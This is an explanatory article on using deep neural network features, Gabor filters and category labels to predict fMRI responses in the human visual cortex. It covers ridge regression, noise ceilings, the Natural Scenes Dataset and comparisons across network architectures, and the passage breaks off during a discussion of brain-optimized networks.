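# Deep neural network features as encoding models of the visual cortex

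## Brain scans, visual features and encoding models

An encoding model of the visual cortex predicts how a measured site in the brain responds to an image. Most such models come from experiments in which people look at photographs inside a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner. The model predicts the response from the image's features, a list of numbers that describes the image. For years researchers designed these features themselves. Agrawal, Stansbury and colleagues (2014), in *Pixels to Voxels*, instead took them from a deep neural network, a computer model that had learned to classify photographs from examples. Since then, such features have given the best predictions across most of the visual cortex. But the fitted models are hard to interpret, and much of the later research asks what we can learn about the brain from a good prediction.

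### What an fMRI scan measures

When neurons become more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows to them. An fMRI scanner detects the change in blood oxygen, so it measures neural activity indirectly and with a delay. After someone glimpses a picture, the signal takes several seconds to peak and several more to fade. For films, *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) handles the lag by giving the model several copies of each feature, each delayed two seconds more than the last, with a separate weight for each copy.

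When the stimuli are photographs, researchers usually reduce the signal to one number per picture. Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, showed a picture every four seconds, so the response to one had not faded when the next appeared. They assumed that all pictures set off a response of the same shape in a given voxel and that overlapping responses add up, and then solved for the height of each response. The encoding model has to predict that height.

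A voxel is the smallest volume a scan resolves, typically about two millimetres on a side. Agrawal and colleagues worked with about 100,000 voxels from the cerebral cortex of each of two people. Each voxel contains a very large number of neurons, and its signal is something like a local average of their activity, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) note in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*. If a voxel responds to both faces and hands, the scan cannot show whether the same neurons respond to both.

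Visual signals reach the cortex in V1, at the back of the head. They then pass through V2 and V4 to areas that respond to objects, faces, bodies and places. This pathway is called the ventral stream. The early areas form maps of the visual field, so neighbouring voxels respond to neighbouring parts of the picture. Neurons in V1 respond best to edges and stripes of a particular orientation and width. Other areas take their names from the kind of picture they respond to most. To find a face area, for example, researchers show a person faces and other objects and mark the voxels that respond more to the faces. The main face areas are the fusiform face area (FFA) and the occipital face area (OFA). The extrastriate body area (EBA) responds to bodies. The parahippocampal place area (PPA), the occipital place area (OPA) and the retrosplenial cortex (RSC) respond to places.

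### From image to features to response

The standard encoding model has two steps, which Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011) set out in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*. A fixed function f first turns the image x into p features, f₁(x) to f_p(x). A weighted sum of the features then gives the predicted response of one voxel:

predicted response = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w_p f_p(x) + b

The weights w₁ to w_p make up the voxel's weight vector, w, and b is a constant. Researchers call the set of features a feature space, because each image is a point in it with one coordinate per feature. All voxels share the same f, and the brain data determine only w and b.

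The first step has to be nonlinear because brain responses do not follow from adding up pixel brightnesses. Moving a face a little to the left changes many pixels but may hardly change the response of a face area. The second step is deliberately linear. Naselaris and colleagues explain why with an example from decoding, in which a flexible enough nonlinear classifier could tell faces from houses using activity in the retina, even though the retina does not sort pictures into those categories. A flexible second step in an encoding model would similarly make it unclear whether a good prediction came from the features or from the step itself. When that step is only a weighted sum, a good prediction is evidence for the feature space, and each feature space amounts to a hypothesis about what a voxel represents.

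### Hand-designed features

Before 2014 researchers relied mainly on oriented filters and category labels. The usual oriented filter is the Gabor filter, a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades out towards its edges. Kay and colleagues laid Gabor filters over greyscale photographs at five scales, with stripes spaced at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 cycles across the analysed region. The filters at each scale sit on a grid with as many rows and columns as there are cycles, from a single position at the coarsest scale to a 16 × 16 grid at the finest. This makes 341 positions, each with filters at eight orientations. Applying a filter means multiplying it with the pixels beneath it, point by point, and adding up the products. The sum is large where the photograph contains edges or stripes that line up with the filter's stripes.

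A small shift of an edge can turn a large positive sum into a negative one. Kay and colleagues therefore used two versions of every filter, a quarter of a cycle apart, squared the two sums, added them and took the square root. The result, contrast energy, measures how much structure of that orientation and width the spot contains, regardless of where the stripes fall. Using contrast energy also makes f nonlinear, and models that used the raw sums fitted the voxels very poorly. Each photograph becomes 341 × 8 = 2,728 contrast energies plus one number for overall brightness. With the constant b, that gives 2,730 free parameters per voxel. Researchers still use Gabor features as a baseline, for example in *A 2D Gabor-wavelet baseline model out-performs a 3D surface model* (2026), a study of areas that respond to scenes.

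Category labels record what a photograph shows. The set that Agrawal and colleagues used as their benchmark has 19 categories, including furniture, vehicles and water. A person marks each category as present (1) or absent (0), so each photograph is represented by 19 ones and zeros. The weight for "vehicle" in a fitted model is the amount that a vehicle adds to the predicted response. Annotators labeled the film clips in the tutorial by Dupré la Tour and colleagues more finely, tagging every two seconds of film with terms from WordNet, a database that links words by meaning.

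With labels, a person carries out the nonlinear step by labelling each picture. This is slow, and Agrawal and colleagues object that it makes the model depend on the labeller's habits, since the same picture could be labelled a rose, a flower, a plant or a shrub. Such labels also omit an object's position and apparent size in the picture. Gabor features suit the early visual areas and labels suit the later ones, so neither suits the whole ventral stream.

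### Features from a trained network

A deep neural network consists of layers of simple computing elements called units. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The first layer takes the image's pixels as input, and each later layer takes the output of the layer before it. In a convolutional layer, each unit receives input from only a small patch of the layer's input, and units at different positions share the same weights, so the layer applies one set of filters across the whole image. In a fully connected layer, each unit receives input from the entire previous layer.

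Agrawal and colleagues used a network with five convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the network's output closer to the correct category. The first layer learns filters that look much like Gabor filters, even though nobody specifies what any unit should detect.

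Researchers freeze the trained network, run the photographs from the brain experiment through it and record the output of every unit in one layer. These outputs are the features f(x), one per unit and often thousands in all. Each layer gives a different feature space, and for each voxel Agrawal and colleagues chose whichever of seven layers predicted best on data reserved for that choice. The weight vector w is fitted to the brain responses and is separate from the network's own weights, which are learned from labelled photographs.

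### Fitting and scoring

Suppose that a person has seen n images, x₁ to x_n, and that one voxel gave the responses r₁ to r_n. Ridge regression, the usual fitting method, finds the w and b that make this quantity as small as possible:

Σᵢ (rᵢ − w·f(xᵢ) − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Here w·f(xᵢ) is the weighted sum of the features of image i, and Σᵢ adds up the squared errors over all n images. The second term penalises large weights. In it, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ, which is zero or more, sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, this is ordinary least squares. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the prediction for every image moves towards the voxel's average response.

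Some restraint of this kind is necessary when features outnumber images, because many different weight vectors can then reproduce the measured responses exactly, noise included, and do badly on new images. Kay and colleagues, who had 1,750 images for 2,730 parameters, used a different method, early stopping. They started all weights at zero, adjusted them in small steps and stopped when the error on a reserved fifth of the responses no longer fell. In ridge regression, the researcher chooses λ by cross-validation, fitting the model with several values on part of the images and keeping the value that best predicts the responses to the rest. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that the penalty is equivalent to assuming in advance that the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, which also makes the fitted weights harder to interpret. For models that combine two feature spaces, such as labels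 and filters, Dupré la Tour and colleagues recommend banded ridge regression, in which each space has its own λ.

Researchers score an encoding model on images they did not use to fit it. Kay and colleagues used 120 such images. One common score is the correlation r between predicted and measured responses across the test images. Another is the share of variance explained, R², which is one minus the ratio of the sum of squared prediction errors to the sum of squared deviations of the responses from their mean. A model whose predictions are all twice too large can still have a perfect r, but its R² will be lower. R² falls below zero when the model does worse than always predicting the mean. Some studies report the square of r as explained variance.

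No model can reach a perfect score on real data, because the same image evokes a somewhat different response each time. Some of the variation comes from the scanner, some from breathing and some from shifts in attention or alertness. The noise ceiling is the highest score possible given this variation. If S is the variance of a voxel's responses that is due to the images, and N the variance of the noise on a single viewing, then averaging over k viewings with independent noise gives a ceiling, as a share of variance, of

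S / (S + N/k)

For a voxel whose noise variance is five times its signal variance, the ceiling is 17% with one viewing, 38% with three and 71% with twelve. Experimenters therefore tend to repeat the test images more often than the fitting images. In the data that Agrawal and colleagues used, people saw each of the 1,260 fitting images twice and each of the 126 test images twelve times.

### Decoding and representational similarity analysis

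Decoding reverses encoding by predicting something about the image from the activity of many voxels. A simple decoder might label each activity pattern "cat" or "dog". If it succeeds on new data, the area contains information about the difference, but this is weak evidence about how the brain computes it. Naselaris and colleagues add that even a perfect decoder would not show what else the area represents, since other features might be just as decodable. An encoding model that reached the noise ceiling, by contrast, would explain all the response variance that is not noise.

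An encoding model can also be used to decode brain activity. Kay and colleagues predicted the activity pattern for each of their 120 test photographs, then compared each measured pattern with all 120 predictions and picked the closest. They identified the right photograph 110 times for one person and 86 times for the other, whereas guessing would be right once on average.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by whether the same pairs of images produce similar responses in both. For every pair of images, the researcher computes the distance between the two response patterns across the voxels of a brain area and enters it in a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix. The outputs of a network layer yield a second table for the same images, and the correlation between the two tables is a common measure of agreement. In its basic form, RSA fits no weights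 and so needs less data than an encoding model. Units that resemble nothing in the brain area still contribute to the distances, whereas a fitted encoding model can give them weights near zero. The two methods can therefore rank the same networks differently.

### The Natural Scenes Dataset

Many later studies fit their models to one collection of scans, the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD). *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, by Allen, St-Yves and colleagues, describes how eight people were scanned over a year in a scanner with a strong 7-tesla magnet and voxels of 1.8 millimetres. Each person was meant to see 10,000 colour photographs three times each. Of these, 9,000 were shown to nobody else and 1,000 were shown to all eight people, for a total of 73,000 different photographs. Each photograph stayed on the screen for three seconds, followed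 by a one-second gap. The participants kept their eyes on a central point and reported whether they had seen the photograph at any earlier point in the experiment.

Four people finished all 40 sessions, and the other four completed 30 to 32 because of summer absences and the planned shutdown of the scanner. Together they saw 70,566 distinct images, with each person seeing between 9,000 and 10,000. The missed sessions affected the shared set most. According to *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, all eight people saw 907 of the 1,000 shared images at least once, but only 515 the full three times. Allen and colleagues still estimate that, after adjusting for noise, NSD holds about 22 times as much usable data as BOLD5000, the next largest collection of its kind.

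In NSD, the noise ceiling of a typical visual voxel is 36% of the variance, or a correlation of 0.60, when responses are averaged over three viewings. A model that reaches r = 0.42 in such a voxel explains about 18% of the variance, roughly half of what any model could. *The Algonauts Project 2023 Challenge* (Gifford, Lahner and colleagues, 2023), a public contest in predicting NSD responses, scores entries the same way, dividing the squared correlation by the noise ceiling.

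These ceilings are probably higher than ordinary volunteers would give, because Allen and colleagues screened 14 people and kept the eight with the best data, judged partly by how still they held their heads. The photographs all come from Microsoft's Common Objects in Context (COCO), a collection of everyday scenes. Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue that a test on new images supports claims only about the population those images came from, so a high score on held-out NSD photographs is not yet evidence about responses to line drawings or single objects on a blank background.

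## Predicting responses to new images, from hand-designed to learned features

### What filters and labels could predict

Until 2014, researchers used one kind of model for the early visual areas and another for the later ones. Kay and colleagues fitted their Gabor model to V1, V2 and V3 in two people, both co-authors. Among voxels with a clear signal, the share that the model predicted better than chance fell from 94% in V1 to 85% in V2 and 61% in V3 in one person, and from 93% to 79% to 62% in the other. Noise probably does not explain the drop, because they excluded the noisiest voxels. Kay and colleagues attributed the drop to Gabor features suiting V1 better than the areas after it. The model did poorly in V4.

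In the early areas, though, the model captured more than a voxel's receptive field, the part of the visual field to which it responds. Kay and colleagues also fitted a simpler model that kept only the receptive field's position and size, and used each model to pick out the photograph a person had seen from a set of candidates. Extrapolating from sets of up to 1,000 images, they estimated that accuracy would fall to 10% at about 130,000 candidates for the simpler model and about 3 billion for the Gabor model. Most of that difference came from the voxels' preferences for stripes of a particular width, and less from their preferences for orientation.

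Category labels worked better for the later areas. Naselaris, Prenger and colleagues (2009), in *Bayesian reconstruction of natural images from human brain activity*, found that a photograph's category alone explains much of the variance in the responses of anterior visual areas, which are further forward in the brain. But nobody had a good set of features for V4 and the lateral occipital area (LO), which lie between the early and anterior areas.

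### The first test of network features

Agrawal and colleagues wanted one model that started from the pixels and worked along the whole visual pathway. They reused scans of two people who had looked at colour photographs of natural scenes. They compared features from the seven layers of their network with the 19 category labels from the 2009 study and with the Fisher vector, a feature space from computer vision.

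A Fisher vector summarises the small patches that make up a photograph. A standard hand-designed algorithm first describes the edge orientations in patches taken from a grid at several scales. A statistical model, fitted beforehand to thousands of random unlabelled patches, supplies 64 prototypes. The features record how far the photograph's patches lie, on average, from each prototype.

Agrawal and colleagues fitted all three feature spaces with the same kind of penalised linear regression and counted a voxel as predicted if the correlation on the test images exceeded 0.33. In V1 and V2, the network and the Fisher vectors both beat the labels. In the higher areas, the network roughly matched the labels, beating them only in a few places such as the occipital face area and the extrastriate body area. The network also predicted better than the Fisher vectors in the early areas and in V4 and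 LO, while in the higher areas the two gave very similar predictions. The main advantages of the network over labels in the higher areas were therefore that nobody had to annotate the photographs shown in the scanner and that the same network also predicted responses in V1.

However, the network's features depend on labels that people gave to about a million training photographs. Overlap between those photographs and the ones shown in the scanner would make the test less convincing, so Agrawal and colleagues searched for duplicates and found five among their 1,386 images. They also used the fitted models to look for the pictures that would drive a voxel most and to divide the body area into two clusters.

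### Learned features against Gabor filters

In V1, the network had so far outperformed only Fisher vectors and labels, and labels are a weak baseline there. *Unsupervised Feature Learning Improves Prediction of Human Brain Activity* (Güçlü and van Gerven, 2014) compared learned features directly with Gabor filters, using the scans from Kay and colleagues. The learned features came from sparse coding, which uses unlabelled images to learn filters, only a few of which respond strongly to any one image patch.

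They arranged 625 filters on a square grid and trained them on 50,000 patches of 32 × 32 pixels. A second layer summed the squared outputs of each 5 × 5 neighbourhood of filters, and training made these sums sparse. As a result, neighbouring filters came to prefer similar orientations and stripe widths but different exact stripe positions, so the sums behave much like the contrast energies of a Gabor model, except that the filters are learned. Each photograph yielded 10,000 such sums, compared with 10,921 features for the Gabor model.

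The learned features explained more variance than the Gabor features in all three areas. Among voxels where a model reached an R² of at least 0.1, the mean R² in V1 was 0.28 for learned features and 0.24 for Gabor features. In V3 it was 0.21 for learned features and 0.16 for Gabor features. More voxels also reached the threshold with learned features, 28% against 24% in V1 and 11% against 6% in V3. When Güçlü and van Gerven used the models to identify the 120 test photographs among 9,264 candidates, they identified 61% correctly with the learned features and 49% with the Gabor features.

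Part of this lead may come from tolerance to small shifts. When Güçlü and van Gerven shifted the test images by 0.8 degrees of visual angle, the gap in mean R² grew from 0.05 to 0.11. Still, the experiment showed that learning from natural images without labels can improve predictions, even in areas where researchers already had a fairly good hand-designed model.

### Deeper layers for later areas

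The same two researchers then used a deep network in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Güçlü and van Gerven, 2014). They used data from one of the two people scanned by Kay and colleagues and fitted a separate ridge regression from each of the network's eight layers to each of 25,915 voxels. They assigned every voxel to the layer that predicted it best in cross-validation on the 1,750 fitting images. Only 13% of the voxels then passed a significance test.

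Among these voxels, the average best layer was 1.8 in V1, 2.3 in V2, 3.0 in V4 and 4.9 in the lateral occipital complex, a group of object-responsive areas. The best layer was thus deeper in each successive area, even though the network was trained to classify objects without any brain data. The network's features grow more complex with depth, from something like Gabor filters and textures to object parts and whole objects.

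Prediction accuracy fell along the pathway, from a median correlation of 0.51 in V1 to 0.46 in V2 and 0.30 in both V4 and the lateral occipital complex. These medians cover only the voxels that passed the test, so a typical voxel would score lower. Güçlü and van Gerven found that accuracy was higher in voxels with better signal quality, so the lower scores in later areas do not by themselves mean that the deep layers describe those areas less well.

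They also compared the areas by using voxel responses to identify which photograph had been viewed. With voxels from V1 and V2, they picked the right photograph from 120 candidates 98% of the time, and with voxels from V4 and the lateral occipital complex, 55% of the time. When the later areas led to a wrong choice, the chosen photograph usually resembled the right one more in meaning than in layout. Combining all four areas gave 100% accuracy, even with 1,870 candidates. So the later areas added information that the early ones lacked, although they performed much worse alone.

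Recordings from single neurons gave similar evidence. Güçlü and van Gerven note that Yamins and colleagues had predicted the responses of individual neurons in macaque monkeys with networks optimised for performance on a task. The neurons were in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), at the far end of the monkey ventral stream. Single-neuron evidence matters for the human results because a voxel averages over so many neurons that a model could predict its response well without describing any of them. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) compared models with brains using representational similarity analysis. *Modeling the Human Visual System* (Saha, Chadha and Khosla, 2024) lists that study among eight that support the match between early layers and early areas and between late layers and higher areas.

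### Separating "where" from "what"

Researchers assign each voxel to a single layer partly because these networks are large. In a convolutional layer, each filter produces a feature map, a grid of outputs with one value for every position in the image. *The feature-weighted receptive field* (St-Yves and Naselaris, 2017) used a network whose first layer has 96 maps of 55 × 55 positions. A regression with a separate weight for every value would have to estimate 290,400 weights for that layer alone from 1,750 images.

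Their model avoids this by assuming that a voxel responds to one region of the visual field and that the region is the same for every feature. It predicts the response as

predicted response = Σₖ wₖ Σₓ,ᵧ g(x, y) φₖ(x, y)

Here φₖ(x, y) is the value of feature map k at position (x, y), and g is a round, bell-shaped window that gives most weight to its centre. Three numbers define the window, two for the position of its centre and one for its radius. The window specifies which part of the image the voxel responds to, and the weights wₖ specify how much each feature map contributes to the response. Each map needs only one weight, however fine its grid, so the first layer needs 96 weights instead of 290,400. The model can therefore include all the layers at once, with 4,424 weights in total.

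For each voxel, St-Yves and Naselaris tried 2,250 candidate windows. They learned the weights for each window on 80% of the fitting data and kept the window with the smallest error on the remaining 20%. They ran this procedure on the Kay data with network features and with 96 maps of Gabor outputs. Because both versions pool over space in the same way, the comparison mostly reflects the features. They also fitted the usual regression from the single best layer.

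In V4 and the other areas beyond V3, the network version outperformed the two other models in 74% of voxels on average. In V1, V2 and V3, it outperformed the single-layer regression in 87% of voxels, but its advantage over Gabor features was small. It had no advantage near the centre of gaze, where Gabor features did better for voxels that prefer fine stripes. The Gabor features' lead disappeared when St-Yves and Naselaris looked only at voxels that prefer stripes coarser than two cycles per degree, which suggests that the network's features lacked some fine detail.

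Results from this model also qualify the neat gradient of layers across visual areas. The correlation between predicted and measured responses is the sum of one contribution from each layer. Layers five and above contributed little in V1 and V2 and more in later areas, as expected, but several layers contributed in every area. St-Yves and Naselaris point out that layers carry overlapping information. One layer might explain 90% of the explainable variance in a V1 voxel and the next layer 85%, most of it the same variance. Assigning the voxel to the best layer alone hides how small the difference is.

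### Captions and networks trained on brain responses

Good features can now also come from models trained on tasks other than image classification. CLIP, for example, is trained on pictures with captions to give each picture and its own caption similar lists of numbers. Saha and colleagues describe earlier work that found CLIP predicted responses in higher visual areas better than networks trained on pictures alone, and attributed this to language. But CLIP also learned from different pictures, so only controlled comparisons can show how much of the advantage comes from language.

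Doerig and colleagues predicted responses from human-written captions, without using the images. According to Saha and colleagues, they used MPNet, a language model, to turn each caption into a list of numbers, then used ridge regression to predict the responses of people who saw the photographs. This worked well in the higher visual areas, although MPNet had learned from text alone. Like hand labelling, the method needs a person to describe each image. It can be used with the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) because four or five annotators had captioned every photograph. Its success is less surprising given the 2009 result with categories, since a caption names the main objects and adds other information. Saha and colleagues leave open whether the predictions depend mostly on the nouns or also on actions and spatial relations.

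Another option is to train the network on brain responses. Saha and colleagues compared such a network with ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and with two kinds of caption features. They used data from four people in NSD, fitting the models on 35,000 images and testing them on the 1,000 shared ones. The single-caption features describe the whole photograph. For the dense-caption features, they divided each photograph into an 8 × 8 grid, had a language model caption each square and kept the captions in their grid positions. The scores below are correlations corrected for noise, with 1 the best possible. V1 to V3 refer to the ventral half of each area, and the last three columns to groups of higher areas.

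| Features in Saha and colleagues | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | Higher ventral | Higher lateral | Higher dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Network trained on brain responses | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Single caption | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Dense captions | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

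If the correction divides each score by the highest attainable correlation, squaring the corrected score gives the share of explainable variance that a model captures. By this measure, the best model captures about 76% in V1 but only 37% in the higher ventral areas, where most of the explainable variance is still missing whichever features the model uses.

The rows differ in their readout, the step that maps features to voxels, so comparing them takes some care. The single-caption model used ridge regression. All the others used a new readout that passes the photograph through a pretrained ResNet-50 to determine how to shift, stretch or rotate the feature maps and each voxel's window for that image. The dense-caption model therefore receives information from the picture itself, and the network trained on brain responses also uses a classifier. Saha and colleagues report that the new readout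 improves accuracy by 7% to 53% over ridge regression, which is more than most of the gaps between the image classifier and the network trained on brain responses.

Even so, a network can learn usable features from only 35,000 images and the responses to them, whereas the classifier had more than a million labelled photographs. Some such models are now available ready-made, including the Brain Encoding Response Generator's *fmri-nsd-fwrf* convolutional networks, which were trained end to end on NSD, from image to voxel, with the feature-weighted receptive field as their last stage.

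A less demanding option is to adjust a trained classifier. Mulrooney, Li and Brockmeier (2026), in *Contrastive learning to fine-tune feature extraction models for the visual cortex*, did this with AlexNet, an early image classifier. They adjusted it separately for each person, brain area and hemisphere in NSD, which produced 280 networks. They trained each network so that its features for a photograph matched the response to that photograph better than responses to other photographs. They then fitted and tested ridge regressions on images that this training had not used.

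Predictions improved across the visual cortex, most of all in V1 to V4. The early-area features also improved predictions for nine people from another dataset, raising the average correlation by 8.1% over the original AlexNet. But the adjusted networks became worse at classifying images, especially those adjusted to early areas. This suggests that training on object names misses some of what early visual areas respond to.

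### An exception in V1

By 2026, several results suggested that classifiers are not ideal models of the early visual areas. Mendki, Srivastava and Soni (2026), in *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity*, asked whether classifiers model V1 better than older hand-designed models, which Yamins and colleagues' networks had greatly outperformed in IT. They compared a broad set of networks with HMAX, a 1999 model that alternates oriented filters with steps that keep only the strongest nearby response. They used the V1 responses of all eight NSD participants to 515 photographs and the best-fitting layer of each model.

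In this conference abstract, Mendki and colleagues report that the most modern networks were equal to or worse than HMAX as models of V1, even though they were better models of IT. HMAX came first in representational similarity analysis and was statistically tied with the best when they matched individual units to individual voxels. They also used ridge regression, but do not claim that HMAX came first outright on that measure. An earlier abstract with the same title, from 2025, had put HMAX first on unit-to-voxel matching as well.

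The choice of measure probably matters a great deal here, because units unlike anything in V1 lower a network's similarity score but need not harm a ridge regression. The finding is therefore compatible with the high prediction scores that Saha and colleagues report for networks in V1, and they did not test a hand-designed model. The finding also fits what St-Yves and Naselaris found near the centre of gaze. A study that claims a network is the best model of V1 should at least compare it with a good hand-designed model.

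More capable networks will not necessarily close the gap. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found on three benchmarks that deep networks' match to primate perception and neural responses had levelled off, and in some cases worsened, as the networks reached or passed human accuracy on visual tasks.

### What a held-out score supports

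When a feature space predicts a voxel's responses to new images, researchers can conclude that the voxel's activity contains some of the information in those features. Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2022) draw this conclusion but warn against comparing feature spaces only to pick the best one, because a brain area often represents several at once. Suppose that labels and network features each explain 20% of a voxel's variance. Researchers can't tell from these separate scores whether the two sets explain the same variance. If a joint model also explains 20%, they do. If it explains 40%, each set explains variance that the other doesn't.

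In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used fMRI data from eight people to examine which dimensions of the brain's response pattern a model recovers. Activity in the early visual cortex varied along a fairly small number of dimensions, and models with identical prediction scores could recover different ones.

Small differences in score are also hard to attribute to the features alone. St-Yves and Naselaris noted that accuracy depends on many incidental choices, and that another equally reasonable set might have narrowed their model's lead over single-layer regression. Saha and colleagues likewise found a large effect of the readout when they compared newer models.

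A model's prediction score does not show how the brain produces its responses. Many properties occur together in everyday photographs, so a model can predict a voxel's response from one property when the neurons respond to another. Rodríguez, Yu and colleagues therefore argue in *Beyond neural predictivity* that predictive scores do not specify a mechanism, and they test models on their tolerance to changes in an object's size on the retina. Models of V1 can be checked especially directly because decades of experiments with simple patterns have established how V1 behaves. In *State-of-the-art DNN models of primary visual cortex only partially predict results*, Prokop (2026) ran those classical experiments on leading networks trained to predict neural responses, and the networks only partly reproduced the known results.

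## Comparing many networks on the same brain data

A network's prediction score depends partly on the photographs, the people scanned and the readout. To find out what makes one network a better model than another, researchers keep these fixed, change only the network, and check which network properties go with higher scores. The properties they usually compare are the architecture (how many units there are and how they connect), the task the network learned, and the images it learned from, often called its visual diet.

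Ready-made networks tend to differ in several of these respects at once. If a newer network has more layers, a different task and far more training images than an older one, nobody can tell which difference raised its score. A controlled contrast compares networks that differ in only one respect. For example, *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* describes new versions of one model trained on different image collections, including ImageNet, a second set of object photographs and a set of scenes. More varied images might give the model richer features, but ImageNet's close, centred views of objects might be well suited to modelling the object areas.

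### Nine architectures before and after fitting

*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine image classifiers with very different architectures, all trained on the same ImageNet task. The networks had 8 to 201 layers and 1.24 million to 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The brain data came from 24 people who saw 62 pictures of faces, bodies, objects and places, and the main region to predict was human IT.

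Storrs and colleagues used RSA with an added fitting step. Basic RSA gives two networks different scores if they contain the same features in different proportions, for example if both have learned filters for every orientation but most of one network's units respond to a single orientation. To allow for this, Storrs and colleagues reduced each layer to 100 principal components, the perpendicular axes along which its responses to 3,020 other photographs varied most. For each component, they computed a table of distances between the 62 pictures. They then looked for the weighted sum of these tables that best matched the table from the brain, and combined the layers with a second weighted sum. They fitted the weights on some of the people and pictures and scored the result on others.

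The study also tested untrained copies of each network, with random weights. The table gives the average share of explainable variance in IT that the nine networks captured. All four values include the weighting of whole layers, so "fitting" refers only to weighting components within a layer.

| Storrs and colleagues, IT | Before fitting | After fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | 12% | 21% |
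| Trained networks | about 20% | 48% |

Training the networks and fitting their features to the brain data each improved the match to IT, and doing both improved it much more. Storrs and colleagues conclude that learning to classify objects gives a network features that matter in IT, but in different proportions from those in IT.

Fitting also made the architectures harder to tell apart. Before fitting, 8 of the 36 pairs of trained networks differed by more than the people differed from one another, but no pair did afterward. MobileNet scored lowest when untrained and unfitted, and highest after training and fitting. Neither depth nor ImageNet accuracy was significantly related to the score. But with only nine networks, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.67 to be significant, so Storrs and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect. A set of 62 pictures also limits how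 much good models can differ.

Networks with similar scores can all be incomplete models. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, used RSA to compare 14 networks with human fMRI responses. They too found similar results across architectures and types of training, including for recurrent networks, which feed some of their output back into earlier processing. But in their data the networks did not fully capture higher-level responses to real objects, and they fell short on both lower- and higher-level responses to artificial objects.

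### Training images and tasks

Storrs and colleagues compared nine networks that had learned one task from nearly the same photographs, so they could not show the effect of changing the task or the photographs. Conwell and colleagues (2024) compared architectures, tasks and training images. According to *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), they found that very different architectures can reach similar scores, and that the variety of the training images had the most consistent effect. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* similarly concludes, from a wider set of studies of brains and behaviour, that training data and task often matter more than architecture or size once researchers control for other factors.

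One plausible reason is that a linear readout can reweight a network's features but cannot add ones the network doesn't compute. Two architectures trained on the same photographs may learn much the same features in different proportions, and fitting the readout largely removes this difference. But a network trained on a narrow set of images may lack some features altogether.

The best training task seems to depend on the visual area. *Only Brains Align with Brains* also describes an RSA comparison by Sartzetaki and colleagues (2024), in which networks trained on video matched the early visual areas best. For the higher ventral and dorsal areas, training on a task that involved the meaning of what was shown mattered more.

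### What untrained networks achieve

An untrained network still passes the image through layers of small filters and nonlinear steps, so its outputs carry information about edges, contrast and position that a readout can use, even though the filters are random. An abstract on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted*, reports that random-weight networks that are complex enough predict early visual areas well, but not late ones. This fits Storrs and colleagues' finding that training more than doubled the score in IT once they had fitted the features.

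A suitable architecture can raise the scores of random networks further. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an evolutionary search that repeatedly altered convolutional architectures and kept those that matched the brain best. Even with random weights, the resulting networks scored higher than trained classifiers, both with regression and with RSA. However, the search fitted the architectures to brain data, even though the weights were not trained.

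Some studies have reported that ordinary untrained networks match or beat trained ones in V1. Leutenegger had published such a result, then traced it in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) to how the voxel responses were prepared. Voxels differ in their average response, and these averages form a profile that all images share. If the analysis doesn't remove this profile, the RSA distance between two images depends largely on how strongly each one drives V1 overall, which follows the image's contrast. Distances in the untrained network depend on overall response strength even more than those in the trained network, and this was enough to give the untrained network the better match.

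In NSD, the untrained network's RSA correlation was 0.116 higher than the trained network's before Leutenegger removed the differences in response strength from both tables, and 0.009 lower afterward. With ridge regression, the trained network did better in all eight people in NSD. It also did better in a second dataset with three people.

These were small networks trained on images only 32 pixels wide. In NSD they reached just 10–15% of the lower estimate of the noise ceiling, and simple maps of local brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of them. Leutenegger's results therefore identify a likely artefact in some RSA comparisons, but they provide little evidence about how well a large trained network can predict V1.

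### Good prediction without a hierarchy

Storrs and colleagues also checked whether later layers match later areas. After fitting the features, they found the best match to V1 about 48% of the way through a network and the best match to IT about 70% of the way through. Before fitting, the best matches were at 59% for V1 and 56% for IT, so the order did not hold.

*How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes the usual interpretation of the match between network layers and visual areas. On this view, the areas are successive stages of one computation that ends in recognising objects, and they represent different things because some are further along than others. If so, a model that lacks these stages should predict the areas' responses less well.

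*Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (St-Yves, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with networks trained from scratch on NSD responses in V1 to V4. One network had a single chain of layers for all four areas. The other had four branches, each of which learned to predict one area without input from the other branches. Each voxel's readout could use every layer of its chain or branch.

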